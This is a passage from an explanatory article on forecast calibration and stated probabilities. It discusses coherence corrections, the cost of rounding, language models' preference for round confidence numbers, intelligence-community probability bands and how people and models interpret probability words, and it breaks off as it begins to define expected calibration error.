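The repair is guaranteed to lower the total squared error, but not the error in each figure. If 55% was a good estimate of the chance of passing, the repair has made that figure worse. The guaranteed gain is also small when the contradiction is small. In the stock example, moving each figure by 0.0111 lowers the total squared error by only 0.0004.

Larger contradictions arise when a system divides related questions among several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes four models that each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the largest IPO of a US AI startup in 2026. The sectors covered every possibility, so the answers should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 250%. The nearest coherent set of probabilities lowers each answer by about 37 percentage points. On 1,876 groups of logically connected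 questions, this kind of correction improved Brier scores clearly for three types of connection and marginally for the fourth, "A or B".

The guarantee assumes that the logical connection holds. If a website resolves "A or B" under slightly different rules from "A" and "B", forcing the probabilities to fit can make them worse. Kotawala also tried giving the models retrieved information, telling them in the prompt that the outcomes covered every case, and asking another model to combine the answers, but each of these either didn't help or made things worse. Another method works but takes more queries. Every model answers every question, and each model's set of probabilities is corrected before the sets are averaged. The result is coherent because an average of coherent sets is always coherent.

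*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) offers a simpler repair for quiz answers. The model proposes rival answers, states its confidence in each answer separately, and then divides by the sum. If the model gives 90% to 1963 as the year of the measles vaccine, 80% to 1971 and 30% to 1957, its adjusted confidence in 1963 is 45%. The adjustment mainly targets overconfidence, since a model that also readily accepts the rival answers probably knows little about the question.

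Making a model's probabilities satisfy one consistency rule may not improve them in other ways. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generated related questions for GPT-4o-mini and adjusted its answers to be consistent with one another. It became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but its consistency on other rules and its accuracy did not reliably improve. Training on outcomes looks more promising. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its contradictions, although consistency was not part of the reward.

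Training a model directly for coherence can produce probabilities that fit together but are uninformative or extreme. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an opponent that searched for winning bets. Contradictions between a claim and its opposite fell about a hundredfold, but in half of the first runs the models ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration prevented this. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was almost perfectly coherent but also almost totally confident on most questions. Probabilities close to 0% and 100% can easily fit together even when they are wrong.

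## How much precision a stated probability carries

Some of the stock forecasts in the last section were consistent with one another almost to the fourth decimal place, but that doesn't mean the decimals were informative about the stocks. The same doubt applies to a single estimate, such as the assistant putting the chance of shorter waiting times at 71.3%. The director would probably treat that as 70%, and she might wonder whether even the difference between 70% and 60% is real.

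Digits that carry no information about the outcome are false precision. Anyone with a long list of past estimates and their outcomes can test for it by rounding the estimates and scoring them again. If the rounded estimates are less accurate, the discarded digits carried some information.

### What rounding costs a calibrated forecaster

A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports r has an expected Brier score of (r − p)² + p(1 − p), as the first section showed. So if she is calibrated, rounding p to b adds (p − b)² to her expected score. Rounding 71.3% to 70% adds 0.013², or about 0.0002.

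To get an average cost, divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins of width w and move each forecast to the middle of its bin. If the forecasts are evenly spread, the distance d from the middle is equally likely to be anything between −w/2 and w/2. The average of d² over that range is

w²/12

The table applies this formula to several bin widths. Its last column gives the estimated number of independent forecasts needed for the average loss to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from luck.

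| Bin width | Average rise in Brier score | Forecasts needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredths | 0.000008 | 320,000 |
| Twentieths | 0.0002 | 13,000 |
| Tenths | 0.0008 | 3,200 |
| Sevenths | 0.0017 | 1,600 |
| Thirds | 0.0093 | 300 |
| Halves | 0.0208 | 120 |

The loss from rounding grows with the square of the bin width, so the first few distinctions bring most of the benefit. Going from two bins to ten reduces the loss by 0.02, and going from ten to a hundred reduces it by less than 0.001. The Claude models that Li and colleagues tested beat a constant forecast by about 0.03. For a calibrated forecaster, rounding to thirds could erase about a third of an advantage that size, and rounding to tenths about 3%.

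The numbers in the last column are large because rounding can improve or worsen a forecast's score, depending on the outcome. If waiting times fall, reporting 70% instead of 71.3% makes the score worse by 0.008. If they don't, it makes the score better by 0.018. Both changes are many times larger than the average worsening of 0.0002, so the clinic will never have enough outcomes to learn whether the assistant's second digit makes its forecasts more accurate.

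### Why small probabilities need more digits

The logarithmic score charges more for rounding near 0% and 100%. Moving a calibrated forecast from p to b adds

p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b))

to the expected score. For small changes this is roughly the Brier cost divided by 2p(1 − p). That divisor is 0.5 for an even chance and about 0.02 for a chance of 1%, so the same shift costs far more at the ends of the scale. Rounding 54% to 50% and rounding 1% to 5% both add 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. They add 0.003 and 0.025 to the logarithmic score. Rounding 1% down to zero adds only 0.0001 to the Brier score, but the expected logarithmic score becomes infinite, because the event might happen.

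Decisions about rare events can be just as sensitive. Suppose a break-in would cost the clinic $500,000. The expected loss is $500 if the chance of a break-in is 0.1% and $5,000 if it is 1%, so a $2,000 lock that would certainly prevent the break-in is worth buying only at 1%. Yet rounding 0.1% up to 1% adds less than 0.0001 to the expected Brier score, which makes that score a poor guide to how precisely to state a rare event's probability. Whole percentages are finer than most people need near 50% and too coarse near 0% and 100%. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), spread out the ends of the scale, so that 0.1% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 9%.

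### Rounding 888,328 human forecasts

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, ran the rounding test on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. They could enter any percentage, but 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and 25% were other multiples of five.

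The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and calculated the percentage change in the Brier score for each question. One set of bins followed the seven official bands that US intelligence analysts use for terms such as "even chance", which covers 45 to 55%. They also tried seven equal bins, three bins for low, moderate and high confidence, and two bins for phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. The table gives the mean rise in the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

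| Rounded to | Everyone | Untrained individuals | Trained groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven official bands | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bins | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three bins | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two bins | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

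Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year. Their mean percentage increases in Brier score look large partly because their original scores were so low. If a group gives 97% to something that then happens, its Brier score is 0.0009. Rounding 97% to the middle of the top third, 83.3%, raises the score to 0.028, an increase of about 3,000% but only 0.027 in absolute terms. A few questions like this can dominate a mean of percentages, so the medians are a better guide to a typical question.

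The placement of probability bands can matter as much as their number. Rounding to the official bands reduced superforecasters' accuracy much less than rounding to seven equal bins did. The official bands at each end are only about five points wide, while the equal bins are each 14 points wide, so the lowest one turns a forecast of 0% into 7%.

How much information rounding loses also depends heavily on the forecaster's skill. Untrained individuals lost almost nothing with seven bands, while the best forecasters lost information under every scheme. For each person, Friedman and colleagues estimated the smallest number of bands at which the median loss was no longer statistically significant. This number averaged 11.3 for superforecasters. It was somewhat higher for people who had taken an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, than for others with similar Brier scores. Education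 and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Forecasters who often used probabilities other than multiples of 10% did not benefit more from precision than equally accurate forecasters who seldom did. A forecast of 62% is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster can tell 62% from 65%.

The study measures how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded after people have given them. The researchers didn't ask anyone to forecast in bands, which might have changed how people thought about the questions. The forecasts were also short-term, made an average of 76 days before the question closed, though the results were similar across the time horizons the researchers compared.

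### What a rounding test can miss

A probability's final digits can carry information even if rounding them away does no measurable harm. Suppose a forecaster says 62% for some events and 68% for an equal number of others, and a tester rounds all of them to 65%. If the two groups of events happen 62% and 68% of the time, rounding makes the expected score worse. If both groups happen 65% of the time, the difference between the forecasts was noise, and rounding improves the score. If they happen 63.5% and 66.5% of the time, rounding leaves the expected score unchanged, even though the forecaster could tell the groups apart.

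More generally, let s be the share of the variation within a bin that is real, so that an event with forecast p happens with probability b + s(p − b). Rounding then changes the expected Brier score by

(2s − 1)(p − b)²

This is zero when s is one half, so if a test finds no change, either the digits are about half signal or the test had too few forecasts to detect a change. In an earlier test on tournament forecasts, superforecasters became significantly less accurate when their forecasts were rounded to tenths but not when they were rounded to twentieths. Rounding to twentieths worsens even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's score by only 0.0002, which could easily escape detection, so the result doesn't show that superforecasters can distinguish about 20 levels of probability, as some readers concluded. The same problem affects the figure of 11.3 bins. Friedman and colleagues point out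 that people who answered more questions supplied more data, so smaller losses became statistically significant for them.

Overconfidence complicates the test further. When the researchers rounded everyone's most extreme forecasts into seven equal bins, the logarithmic score improved by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. For superforecasters, it worsened by 70% on average and 55% at the median. Many ordinary forecasters probably said 99% when they should have said something nearer 93%, the middle of the top bin. Rounding would have corrected their overconfidence, and the resulting improvement would have masked any loss of information. Recalibrating the forecasts before rounding them would separate the two effects.

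Instead of rounding, some forecasters prefer to add random noise to the log-odds of each forecast. They increase the noise until the score clearly gets worse and use that amount of noise as the measure of the forecaster's precision. This avoids the erratic jumps that rounding produces in small sets of forecasts. But the method can't detect false precision with the logarithmic score, because noise that averages zero worsens the expected score by the same amount whether or not the event happens.

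For example, moving the log-odds of an 80% forecast up or down by 0.5 with equal chance gives 86.8% or 70.8%. If the event happens, the average score rises from 0.223 to 0.243. If it doesn't, the score rises from 1.609 to 1.629. The increase is 0.020 in both cases, and at every other probability it is also the same whether or not the event happens. The test result therefore depends only on the forecast values, so random numbers would get the same result as excellent forecasts with the same values.

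A more direct test is to estimate s itself. Among forecasts between 60% and 70%, for example, the test checks whether events at 68% happened more often than events at 62%. It fits one slope across all the bins, with a separate average for each bin so that general overconfidence doesn't interfere. The slope is 0 if the digits are pure noise and 1 if they are fully informative. With bins 10 percentage points wide, this test needs about 800 independent forecasts for a true slope of 1 to be two standard errors above zero, while the rounding test needs 3,200.

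### Models' preference for round numbers

Language models give round numbers even more often than the tournament's volunteers did, at least when stating their confidence in an answer. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since superseded.

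Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 in 42% of cases, and Gemini gave 100 in 68%. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Multiples of five made up 89% to 97% of the models' answers, compared with 74% of the human forecasts.

The most common values were also too high. When Gemini said 100, it was right 79% of the time. It was right on 78% of all the questions, so a reader could learn almost nothing from a confidence of 100 about whether a particular answer was correct. These figures imply that Gemini was right about 76% of the time when it gave a lower number. The same paper reports a 0.79 chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, but its other figures allow a chance of at most about 0.6. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's finer comparisons.

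Dai and Wang also tried unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of the answers were still multiples of five. When 60 meant no confidence and 100 meant certainty, the models kept answering near the top, as if the scale still started at 0. On a scale from 3 to 38, the weakest model gave answers clearly outside the range 21% of the time. The number a model writes therefore depends both on how sure it is and on which numbers it tends to write.

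For these models, rounding to the nearest five would change few answers and reduce accuracy very little. Rounding to the nearest ten could reduce accuracy more than the formula implies, because the formula assumes evenly spread forecasts. If a model answers mostly 90, 95 and 100, a single band from 90% to 100% would erase nearly all the distinctions it makes.

### Whether a scale from 0 to 20 works better

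If a model ignores most of a 101-point scale, a shorter scale might lose nothing. Dai and Wang compared scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, adding a seventh model for this test. The 0–20 scale did best for every model, and the 0–5 scale did worst for every model on their main measure.

That measure, called meta-d′, shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers convert each confidence to a fraction of the scale and call it high if it is above a fixed cut-off. They then find what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers have high confidence, convert both shares to positions on a standard normal curve, and subtract the second position from the first. If 70% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones have high confidence, the positions are 0.524 and −0.842, and meta-d′ is 1.366. If the two shares are equal, meta-d′ is zero.

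Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, a similar measure taken at a different cut-off. It averaged 0.70 on the 0–5 scale, 0.82 on the 0–20 scale and 0.76 on the 0–100 scale. For GPT-5.2, it was only slightly higher on the 0–20 scale (0.95) than on the 0–100 scale (0.92).

The researchers used cut-offs for high confidence at 0.9 and 0.95 of each scale's range. These cut-offs treat the scales differently, as the table of high-confidence values shows.

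| Scale | Above 0.9 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 to 20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0 to 50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0 to 100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

On the two shortest scales, only the top value reaches the cut-off, and the prompt defines that value as absolute certainty. A model might give 4 out of 5 to answers it is fairly sure of and 3 to doubtful ones. Even if every 4 is right and every 3 is wrong, both are below the cut-off, so meta-d′ is zero. On the 0 to 20 scale, the same model might give 19 and 15, and the lower cut-off would separate them. The poor result for 0 to 5 may therefore be due more to the cut-off than to the scale.

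This can't explain why 0 to 20 beat 0 to 100, since the longer scale has plenty of values above both cut-offs. But that comparison could also depend on the cut-off. GPT-5.2's most common answer, 95, counts as high confidence under only one of the cut-offs, and the paper doesn't specify which one it used to compare the scales. Calibration error doesn't use a cut-off, and it was also lowest on the 0 to 20 scale. However, when the researchers recalculated it for two models on the general-knowledge questions, using groups with equal numbers of answers, the advantage over 0 to 100 shrank from about 0.03 to 0.003. It would be fairer to compare the scales by the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, calculated separately for each scale.

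The shorter scale might help because it has fewer familiar round numbers to fall back on, which leads the model to make more distinctions. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's answers were as varied as if it had used about seven values equally often on the scale from 0 to 20, but only about three on the scale from 0 to 100.

A six-step scale also did reasonably well in the translation study by Marashian and colleagues. When the two models rated each word with one of six verbal labels, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", their average calibration errors were 0.12 and 0.09, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 when they gave numbers between 0 and 1. Labels were slightly better than numbers for finding errors with one model and worse with the other. Both models are old, and labels may work differently from digits, so this is only weak evidence that a short scale need not do badly.

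### Telling a model to avoid round numbers

One could also ask a model not to round. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 prompts, one of them meant to counter the bias towards round numbers, against a plain request for a forecast. The test used 100 questions about real events in December 2024 and four models from that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt against rounding raised the Brier score by an estimated 0.011, and only two of the other prompts did worse. The increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts, and a simpler analysis put it at 0.007.

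The experiment gives no reason to use such a prompt, but it was too small to show whether the models' finer digits carried any information. Even if the models had been rounding calibrated forecasts to the nearest 10 percentage points, restoring the lost digits would have improved the score by only about 0.0008, well below the standard error of about 0.005 in the simpler analysis. A model can also follow the instruction by writing 71% or 68% instead of 70% without having any more information about the event.

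### How to test model forecasts of real events

Quiz answers can't show how precise a model's forecasts are, partly because the probabilities fall in different parts of the scale. The quiz models mostly answered near the top, while the forecasts that Schoenegger and colleagues collected with the plain prompt were on average only 13 percentage points from 50%. If a forecasting benchmark published every forecast with its question and outcome, anyone could run a rounding test without querying a model again.

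The tester would first count how many forecasts each rounding scheme changes. If nine in ten are already multiples of 5%, rounding to the nearest 5% changes too few forecasts to show much. She would then fit a recalibration rule on half of the questions and apply it to the other half, so that rounding couldn't improve the scores by correcting overconfidence. After that, she would round the forecasts to thirds, sevenths and tenths, compare the scores, and estimate the slope within bins. Forecasts from several models on the same question are scored against the same outcome, so she should count questions rather than forecasts as independent observations, as Friedman and colleagues did.

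If she had 1,500 questions left for scoring, about as many as Li and colleagues used, she could easily detect the loss from rounding to thirds and just barely detect the loss from rounding to sevenths. The rounding test could not detect the loss from rounding to tenths, but the slope test could still show whether those digits carry any information. Forecasts below about 5% would need a separate analysis with the logarithmic score, and many more questions, because few of the events would happen.

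## Ordered bands and probability words

The clinic can't test the second digit of the assistant's estimates, so its director could stop asking for it. The assistant would then tell her that shorter waiting times are "likely", which would always mean a probability of 55 to 80%. "Likely" is a band, one of a few ordered categories that each cover a fixed range of probability.

### Bands, intervals and confidence levels

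A band's range is part of its definition. "Likely" means 55 to 80% for every project with that label, though readers can easily mistake the range for a statement about the project at hand. An interval belongs to a single estimate. If the assistant can only place the chance of shorter waiting times between 50% and 85%, it is expressing uncertainty about the probability itself. A confidence level, such as "low confidence", describes the evidence behind an estimate. Confidence might be low because the director's staffing figures are two years old.

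Suppose someone has two coins, a fair one that she has examined and a bent one that nobody has tossed. She might give heads a 50% chance on both, which puts both in the band "roughly even chance, 45 to 55%". She would have a high confidence level and a very narrow interval for the fair coin, but a low confidence level and an interval that might run from 20% to 80% for the bent one.

US intelligence agencies were slow to separate confidence from likelihood. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which proved badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it, according to a research brief from the National Intelligence University. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "we have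 high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily lose track of which word describes the attack and which describes the evidence.

Forecasting software can also keep probability and confidence separate. The system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) searches the web and updates a record after each step. The record has separate entries for the probability, the confidence level, and the evidence on each side.

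### From "serious possibility" to seven bands

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 CIA essay, that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

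Kent and a colleague first tried to attach odds to 11 common phrases. They gave up because their evidence didn't justify such fine distinctions and the words couldn't convey them. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and drew up a chart with only five levels: 93%, 75%, 50%, 30% and 7%, each with a margin of 5 to 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned phrases such as "serious possibility". Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought this gave language a bogus precision, and the chart never became official. It also had gaps. For example, a 15% chance didn't fit any level.

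ODNI's directive closes the gaps and gives analysts two sets of terms.

| Term | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5 to 20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20 to 45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45 to 55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55 to 80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80 to 95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95 to 99% |

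Other organizations define the same words differently. NATO uses five bands, in which "likely" covers 60 to 90%. An event with an 85% chance is therefore "likely" in a NATO report and "very likely" in an American one.

### How people read the words

Published definitions of probability words do little good if readers don't look at them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports and asked what probabilities the writers had meant. Each person saw the statements in one of four formats. The table compares their answers with the directive's ranges.

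| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 32% | 59% |
| Word, with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Word, with the range shown on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Word, with the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the width the two ranges share divided by the total width they cover. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% shares 10 points with the official range of 5 to 20%, out of 19 covered, so the overlap is 53%. This measure penalizes people who give a narrow range inside the official one, but the best estimates show the same pattern. Fewer than half of the people who had a link clicked on it. Answers also varied more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than for "likely" and "very likely".

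A probability word may be unnecessary when a forecast gives a numerical range. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people a forecast with NATO's probability word, its numerical range, or both. Among those who had first seen NATO's full table, 40% of best estimates fell inside the official range when the forecast gave only the word, compared with 69% when it gave only the range and 69% when it gave both.

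People who saw only the word hardly distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", with a median answer close to 50% for each. This result probably overstates the usual confusion, because the forecast was that half of a group of civilians would survive or die, and "half" may have prompted some people to answer 50%. When Wintle and colleagues asked what the words meant outside any forecast, the average best estimates were 75% for "likely" and 22% for "unlikely".

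Mandel and Irwin conclude that organizations should replace probability words with numbers, either single values or ranges. They also warn that readers may mistake a range printed beside a word for an interval around that particular forecast. But their experiment doesn't show that single percentages are better than bands, because "60% to 90%" is a band with or without a word in front of it.

### How models read the words

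A model may also use "likely" for a different probability than its reader understands. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) tested this in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, published in *npj Complexity* in 2026. They asked models to give the percentage conveyed by each of 17 probability phrases in short passages and compared the answers with a survey of 123 people.

GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's for most of the phrases. The medians were 15 percentage points apart for "likely" and 10 points apart for "probable", "unlikely", "little chance" and "we doubt". They were the same for "about even", "highly likely" and "almost certain". In a summary for general readers, republished by Stuff, Kejriwal gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% while the reader assumes 65%. Both figures fit the directive's definition of "likely", so a shared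 table of bands would not remove this gap.

Switching the prompt from English to Chinese also changed GPT-4's median estimate for some phrases, by 10 points for "highly likely" and by 40 for "we doubt". The larger shift may be due to translation, since a common Chinese verb for doubting something can also mean suspecting that it is true.

When the prompts were about a man or a woman, the GPT models' answers varied less than people's, and for some phrases a model gave the same number every time. Kejriwal writes in his summary that estimates often became more rigid when a prompt changed from "he" to "she". But in the 2024 version of the paper, answers for men and women did not differ significantly at the usual 5% level.

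Tang and colleagues also tested the opposite step, from data to words. For instance, they gave GPT-4 20 measured heights and asked whether the next one was "likely", "maybe" or "unlikely" to be below 99. Twelve of the heights were below 99, which suggests a chance of about 60%. GPT-4 did better than random guessing, but its choice of phrase often failed to follow changes in the data. Asking it to reason step by step clearly helped on only one of four measures of consistency.

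Developers have replaced all the models in this study, so the sizes of the gaps may not apply to current ones. But a more recent paper, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), found that across 80 models, uncertainty inferred from the wording of an answer was better calibrated than the model's stated numbers or its token probabilities. It was also better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. A model's wording can therefore be informative even if a reader has to learn what its phrases mean.

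### Treating a phrase as a distribution

Calibration is hard to measure when forecasts are words, because no single number stands for "likely". In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) represent each phrase as a beta distribution over probabilities from 0% to 100%. Two parameters set the centre and spread of each curve. "Maybe", for example, could be a curve that peaks at 50% and falls away on both sides. For their study of radiologists, they fitted the curves to a survey of how radiologists interpret such phrases.

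Each use of a phrase then counts partly towards several levels of probability. If the curve for "likely" has 30% of its area between 60% and 70%, a report of "likely pneumonia" counts as 0.3 of a forecast at that level. The observed frequency at each level is the sum of these fractions for cases in which pneumonia was present, divided by their sum for all cases.

Recalibration usually adjusts a number, but here there is only a phrase, so the method recommends swapping phrases, such as changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". It treats this as a transport problem that scores each swap by its effect on calibration error and penalizes large changes in how often each phrase appears.

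Wang and colleagues applied the method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the more detailed CT scan as the truth. Calibration varied widely across radiologists and conditions. Findings they described as improbable tended to be present more often than their words implied, and findings they described as probable tended to be present less often.

If the clinic changes a randomly chosen 30% of its "likely" cases to "maybe", two patients with the same evidence can get different words. The researchers chose settings that minimize this inconsistency. The clinic could more simply keep the word and correct the number printed beside it.

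### Asking for a lower and an upper probability

Neither a band nor a single percentage shows the difference between the fair coin and the bent one. A forecaster can show it with imprecise probabilities, giving a lower and an upper probability instead of one figure. A forecaster with a lower probability of 60% and an upper one of 80% would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, sell the same ticket for 80 cents or more, and decline to trade at prices in between.

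*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asks a model, for each possible answer, for the smallest probability it considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. If the lower probabilities add up to more than 1, the procedure repeats the request. Otherwise, one minus their sum is a simple measure of how unsure the model is about the probabilities themselves.

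Suppose the clinic's audit can end in a clean pass, a pass with criticism or a failure. If the assistant gives each outcome a lower probability of 30%, the measure is 0.1, which indicates near certainty that the three are about equally likely. If it gives each a lower probability of 10%, the measure is 0.7, which indicates very little information about the outcomes. The assistant could answer a request for single percentages with a third for each outcome in both cases.

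One test used a letter puzzle in which APPLE becomes BQQMF. The prompt contained solved examples, and the model had to work out the rule and apply it to a new word. More examples should make the model more certain. Yang and colleagues report that ordinary stated uncertainty stayed high as examples were added and errors fell, whereas the new measure fell along with the errors. The model's chosen answer also agreed better with the one whose probability it had given the highest lower bound. A separate prompt that asked for betting prices distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones better than ordinary stated confidence did.

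These gains were on puzzles and questions with known answers, so they may not carry over to forecasts. Intervals are also hard to test. An interval from 5% to 95% will almost never prove wrong or help anyone decide. The width is most useful to the director for showing where to look for more evidence before she spends money.

### Building a set of bands

The best place for an edge between two bands is the probability at which a decision would change. Suppose the waiting-time project costs $39,000 and would save $60,000 if it worked. It is worth funding only if its chance of success is above 65%, since 39,000/60,000 = 0.65. "Likely" covers 55 to 80%, which includes chances on both sides of that threshold, so the director can't use the word to decide whether to go ahead unless the bands have an edge at 65%.

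Bands should also be narrower near 0% and 100%. In the earlier example, a $2,000 lock that prevents a $500,000 break-in is worth buying if the probability of a break-in is above 0.4%, a threshold below the directive's lowest band. Decisions about rare disasters need at least two bands under 1%. Log-odds are a good guide to the widths. The directive's bands each span between 1.2 and 1.7 units of log-odds, except "roughly even chance", which spans only 0.4. Each edge should belong to exactly one band, but the directive puts 20% in both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

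Differences between very narrow bands will mostly be noise. Murphy repeated the same forecasts on betting-market questions with two Gemini models. The repeated runs had an average standard deviation of about 3 percentage points when the models kept a structured record, and about 10 when they didn't. If the underlying estimates are evenly spread and the noise follows a bell curve, 3 points of noise would put a second run in a different band about one time in seven with 25-point bands, and about a third of the time with 10-point bands. With 10 points of noise, the second run would land in a different band more than 40% of the time even with 25-point bands. The clinic should probably expect more than 3 points of noise, because Murphy's prompts included the market's estimate.

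The report to the director should print the range beside every probability word, since a link to the definitions is not enough. It also needs a number for each band, and the midpoint is only a starting value. For example, if the assistant has called 40 past items "likely" and 22 of them happened, the observed rate is 55%, while the midpoint of the band is 67.5%.

With so few cases, the director shouldn't discard the midpoint entirely. She can treat it as if it were 10 earlier cases, of which 67.5% happened, and add these to the record:

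(22 + 10 × 0.675) / (40 + 10) = 28.75 / 50 = 57.5%

So she should read "likely" as about 57.5%. The weight of 10 is a judgement about how much to trust the band's definition. If she gave the definition a weight of 40 cases instead, the result would be about 61%. The choice of weight matters less as outcomes accumulate. If 220 of 400 items had happened, a weight of 10 would give 55.3%.

The correction is worth making, but the assistant wasn't necessarily overconfident. If every item had a true chance of 67.5%, 22 or fewer successes would still occur about one time in 15. Or most of the assistant's original estimates may have been close to 58%, in which case a 55% success rate is about what one would expect. A reader would need those original numbers, not just the labels, to distinguish these explanations.

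Until more outcomes come in, the director has little reason to keep two neighbouring bands separate if their corrected figures are almost equal or in the wrong order. If a corrected figure falls outside its band, she should tell readers the frequency and stop relying on the printed range.

### Asking for a number and reporting a band

Supporters of bands argue that exact numbers suggest more precision than noisy estimates have. A director who sees 71% for one project and 68% for another may fund the first because of a difference that another run of the model would reverse. She is less likely to do this if both projects are labelled "likely". Bands are also quick to check, because she can count how many "likely" outcomes happened. If she has a hundred forecasts with dozens of different percentages, she can learn little about their accuracy until she groups them into bands.

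But even a wide band can be miscalibrated. When Gemini 3.1 Pro gave quiz answers with 100% confidence, only 79% of them were right, and replacing "100%" with "almost certain, 95 to 99%" would have kept most of that error. A small change near the edge of a band can also turn "likely" into "very likely", which makes the change look larger than it is.

Exact numbers avoid the problem at the edges of bands. The directive's bands give 79% and 81% different labels but give 79% and 56% the same one, while the numbers show that 79% is much closer to 81%. Numbers can also be averaged, whereas three runs that return "likely", "likely" and "very likely" have a middle label but no mean. Someone must assign a label a number before it can be given a Brier score or used in an expected-value calculation. Rounding reduces accuracy more for skilled forecasters, so bands suit weak forecasters better than strong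 ones.

The director can get most of the benefits of both by asking the assistant for a number in several separate runs, averaging the answers, and converting the average into a band with a fixed table in a spreadsheet. The model doesn't choose the word, so how it interprets "likely" doesn't matter. Averaging also reduces noise. If single runs are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of five has a standard deviation of about 1.3. Murphy found that forecasts became more accurate as he averaged more runs.

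She keeps the original numbers in a log so that she can later score them, correct them and test how much information their digits add. If an average falls within a point or two of a band edge where her decision would change, she should look at the number itself and treat the choice as close. For the waiting-time project, the report might read: "Likely (a label we use for 55 to 80%). Of 40 past items with this label, 22 happened, and we now read the label as about 57.5%." A separate sentence would give the confidence level: "Our confidence is low because the staffing figures are two years old."

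## Measuring and correcting calibration

Suppose the director's log now holds 100 of the assistant's forecasts and their outcomes, which she has checked. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the assistant used only four probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Happened | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 40% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

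A reliability diagram plots each row of this table as a point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed rate on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks where the two are equal. If a log contains many different percentages, the director first sorts the forecasts into groups, such as 60 to 70%, and plots each group's average forecast against its observed rate.

The assistant's points start above the diagonal at 10% and end below it at 90%. This is the usual pattern of overconfidence, in which unlikely events happen more often than forecast and likely events less often. If every point lay below the diagonal, the assistant would instead be overestimating probabilities across the whole range. The director should also write the number of forecasts beside each point, because a point based on five forecasts looks the same as one based on 500.

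### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group:

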